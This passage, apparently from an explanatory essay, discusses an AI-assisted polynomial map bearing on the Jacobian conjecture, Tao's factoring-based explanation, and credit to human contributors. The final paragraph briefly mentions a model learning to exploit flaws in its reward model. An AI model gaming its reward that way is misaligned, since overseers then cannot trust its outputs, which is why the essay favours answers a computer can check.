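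He then shows that most of the miracle has a familiar explanation. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic x(x − 1)(x − 2), for example, is x times (x − 1)(x − 2), but also (x − 1) times x(x − 2) and (x − 2) times x(x − 1), so nobody can recover the original pair from the cubic alone. But if the root of the linear polynomial differs from both roots of the quadratic, nearby pairs give different cubics. The multiplication is therefore reversible for small changes, though not as a whole.

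The hardest step is selecting a three-dimensional set of such pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that one choice works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it does.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) complain that the AI did not explain its answer. They explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces essentially the same map, including the coefficients, so the remaining task is to find a simple reason for them.

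Mathematicians may therefore find such a result alien at first, but they could check this one immediately and explain most of it within days. Tao's explanation uses ideas about factoring polynomials that mathematicians already knew. In this respect, the result resembles AlphaGo's early corner invasion more than the 549-move win in the chess tablebases. This is one example, though, and a problem that a single formula can settle is unusually easy to check. A long AI-written proof might be correct but much harder to understand.

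People also contributed more to the discovery than they do to a computer's chess game. The blog Windows on Theory notes that chess and Go programs don't need human involvement. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

When answers are easy to check, a system's mistakes are also less dangerous. A model may propose many false counterexamples, but a computer can reject them without trusting the model's judgment. A reward model doesn't provide this protection, because it may share the model's mistake or have flaws that the model has learned to exploit. But even a proof checker checks only the statement someone gives it, so people still have to make sure it is the statement they meant to prove.
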